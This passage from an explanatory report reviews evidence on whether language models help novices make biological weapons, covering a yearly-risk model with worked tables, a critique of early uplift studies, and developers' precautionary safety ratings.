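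None of these interests shows that anyone distorted a result, and Active Site took precautions against distortion. But the studies are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four early studies that Peppin and colleagues list. If the firm misjudged what makes an attack plan feasible, all three could contain the same mistake. Gryphon's owner, Rocco Casagrande, was later one of the six experts who reviewed Righetti's risk model, and Righetti was a senior author of the Active Site trial.

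### From a test result to a yearly risk

Even a perfect trial would measure only how much better people do a task. The risk of an attack also depends on how many people could attempt it, how many want to, and what happens if they do. Righetti, who works at the research non-profit GovAI, built his model to connect task performance to the risk of an attack. Its six inputs are the number of people, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would get past the other obstacles (including the police), the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

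The first four inputs vary with education. The table gives Righetti's estimates without the extra help from future AI, and the results of multiplying them.

| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
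| People who could do both | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The last row adds up to about 0.008 attacks a year, or one about every 120 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20 percent chance of growing into an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 percent. His own figure is slightly lower, at 0.15 percent, because he runs simulations that draw each input from a range.

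His report labels the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. The totals are roughly right only if the row shows the share who get through, so the label seems to be a mistake. The report also gives the figure for the two larger groups as 26 percent in some tables and 33 percent in another.

People with doctorates make up only about 16 percent of those who could do both, but they account for roughly three-quarters of the expected attacks because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as the science graduates. If he is right, no laboratory trial has tested the group that matters most today. But he also says the evidence on how many people would try is among the weakest in the model.

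The next table shows how the yearly chance of an epidemic varies when some inputs change and the rest stay the same. The figures come from the same simple multiplication.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates are twice as likely to try | 0.19% |
| 40% of people with doctorates could make a virus, instead of 20% | 0.28% |
| 11% of science graduates could make a virus, instead of 1% | 0.47% |
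| Both changes for science graduates | 0.82% |
| All the changes in Righetti's main scenario | 1.14% |

A ten-point rise in the graduates' ability roughly triples the risk, while doubling their attempt rate alone raises it by only about a fifth. Together, the two changes make the risk five times as high, because the newly capable graduates would also be more likely to try. Righetti finds the same pattern in his simulations and warns that ignoring it could lead to a large underestimate of the risk. But a trial with volunteers can't show whether a helpful model would lead more people to attempt an attack.

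In the main scenario, Righetti adds the higher success rate for people with doctorates and assumes that the third group becomes ten times as capable and twice as likely to try. The scenario also includes AI help with operational planning, but he leaves the third row unchanged. He reasons that the newly capable people would be less able on average, which would roughly cancel out the help.

He puts the deaths at 2,000 a year without the extra help and 14,000 in the main scenario. These don't match his other figures, since an epidemic in his model kills 2.5 million people and 0.15 percent of that is 3,750. He calls the totals expected deaths, which normally means an average, but they appear to be medians from his simulations. A small chance of an enormous epidemic pulls the average well above the median, so on his own assumptions the expected number would be higher.

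Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI helps more than it has in tests so far. In the scenario, a laboratory trial shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points, and graduates with AI write attack plans that average 7 on RAND's nine-point scale. Neither Active Site's trial nor RAND's exercise reached those levels. Newer models might reach them, but the 1 percent figure is an estimate of what would follow if they did.

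The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's, but the agreement is less reassuring because they had read a draft with his estimates before giving their own. The six experts' median estimate rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, a factor of three, compared with a factor of seven for Righetti's. On some inputs, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. The uncertainty also grew with each step away from the laboratory. The reviewers' combined range covered about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

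The risk model leaves out states, larger groups and attacks that don't spread from person to person, so it understates the total risk from biological weapons. It may overstate the risk from a language model with good safeguards, since its main scenario assumes that nobody has added further protection. Righetti thinks the numbers would justify specific safeguards, which he compares to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

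### The case that the evidence was weak

Peppin and colleagues raised the more basic objection in 2024 that the evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. They argued that finding information is an early step and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They knew of no experiment that had tested whether information from a language model helped anyone with those later steps. The two studies with full results and an internet-only group, RAND's and OpenAI's, had found no statistically significant uplift even in finding information.

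They concluded that the language models available to the public did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. But they wrote that dismissing the possibility of future danger altogether "would be irresponsible". They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps and to pay more attention to AI tools built for biology.

Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the evidence was fair, but their conclusion went further than the evidence allowed, because neither RAND's trial nor OpenAI's could rule out a moderate benefit. They also wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. But in RAND's trial, the cells with one of the two models scored slightly higher than the internet-only cells, while the cells with the other scored lower. Peppin and colleagues' own table also describes the statistical significance of Anthropic's result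 as unclear.

Part of the argument is out of date, because some later tests have found significant uplift in getting and using information. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, people without expert training had much higher odds of writing a feasible virus protocol if they used a model, and Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices on written biology questions.

The argument about laboratory work has held up better. Peppin and colleagues said nobody had studied this step. Active Site's trial was the first large test of it and found no significant benefit. That result arguably supports their argument, but only for novices using models from mid-2025. Peppin and colleagues also expected the risk from specialised biological tools to come mainly from states and other sophisticated users, because the tools were hard to operate. AI agents that can operate the tools make that assumption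 less safe.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Developers must decide how to release a model long before anyone can run a trial like Active Site's on it. In 2024, OpenAI judged that its o1-preview and o1-mini models posed limited risk, because people without expertise would still need hands-on skills that the models could not replace. In July 2025, it rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biology, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

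Anthropic had applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 two months earlier for much the same reason, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

By September 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

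Anthropic said it held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and the two models are close enough to suggest similar caution about Opus 5.5. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report, so two models that both fall short of the upper threshold may have been judged against different standards.

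A precautionary rating of "High" or CB-1 means only that the developer couldn't confidently exclude a dangerous level of help. It doesn't measure how much the model has helped people. Suppose a company sets its limit at a gain of ten percentage points. In a trial, 20 percent of the internet-only group and 23 percent of the group with the model complete the task, so the measured uplift is three points.

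| People in each group | Measured uplift | 95% interval | Can the company rule out ten points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 points | −13 to 19 | No |
| 800 | 3 points | −1 to 7 | Yes |

The model and the measured uplift are the same in both rows, but a cautious company would give the model a higher rating after the small trial than after the large one. The rating depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the model. A higher rating for a new model could mean that it is more capable, that the tests were less conclusive or that the company has become more cautious.

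Such ratings can still be sensible. Wrongly releasing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one, and that harm could be impossible to undo. Biologists do lose time and some useful answers when a harmless model is restricted, as Anthropic evidently recognised when it loosened the blocks on Fable 5. A company can reasonably act on a risk it thinks is unlikely, provided nobody later cites the decision as proof that the risk was real.

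The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It adds that it remains hard to tell how much material barriers still hold attackers back. The report calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to a serious threat.
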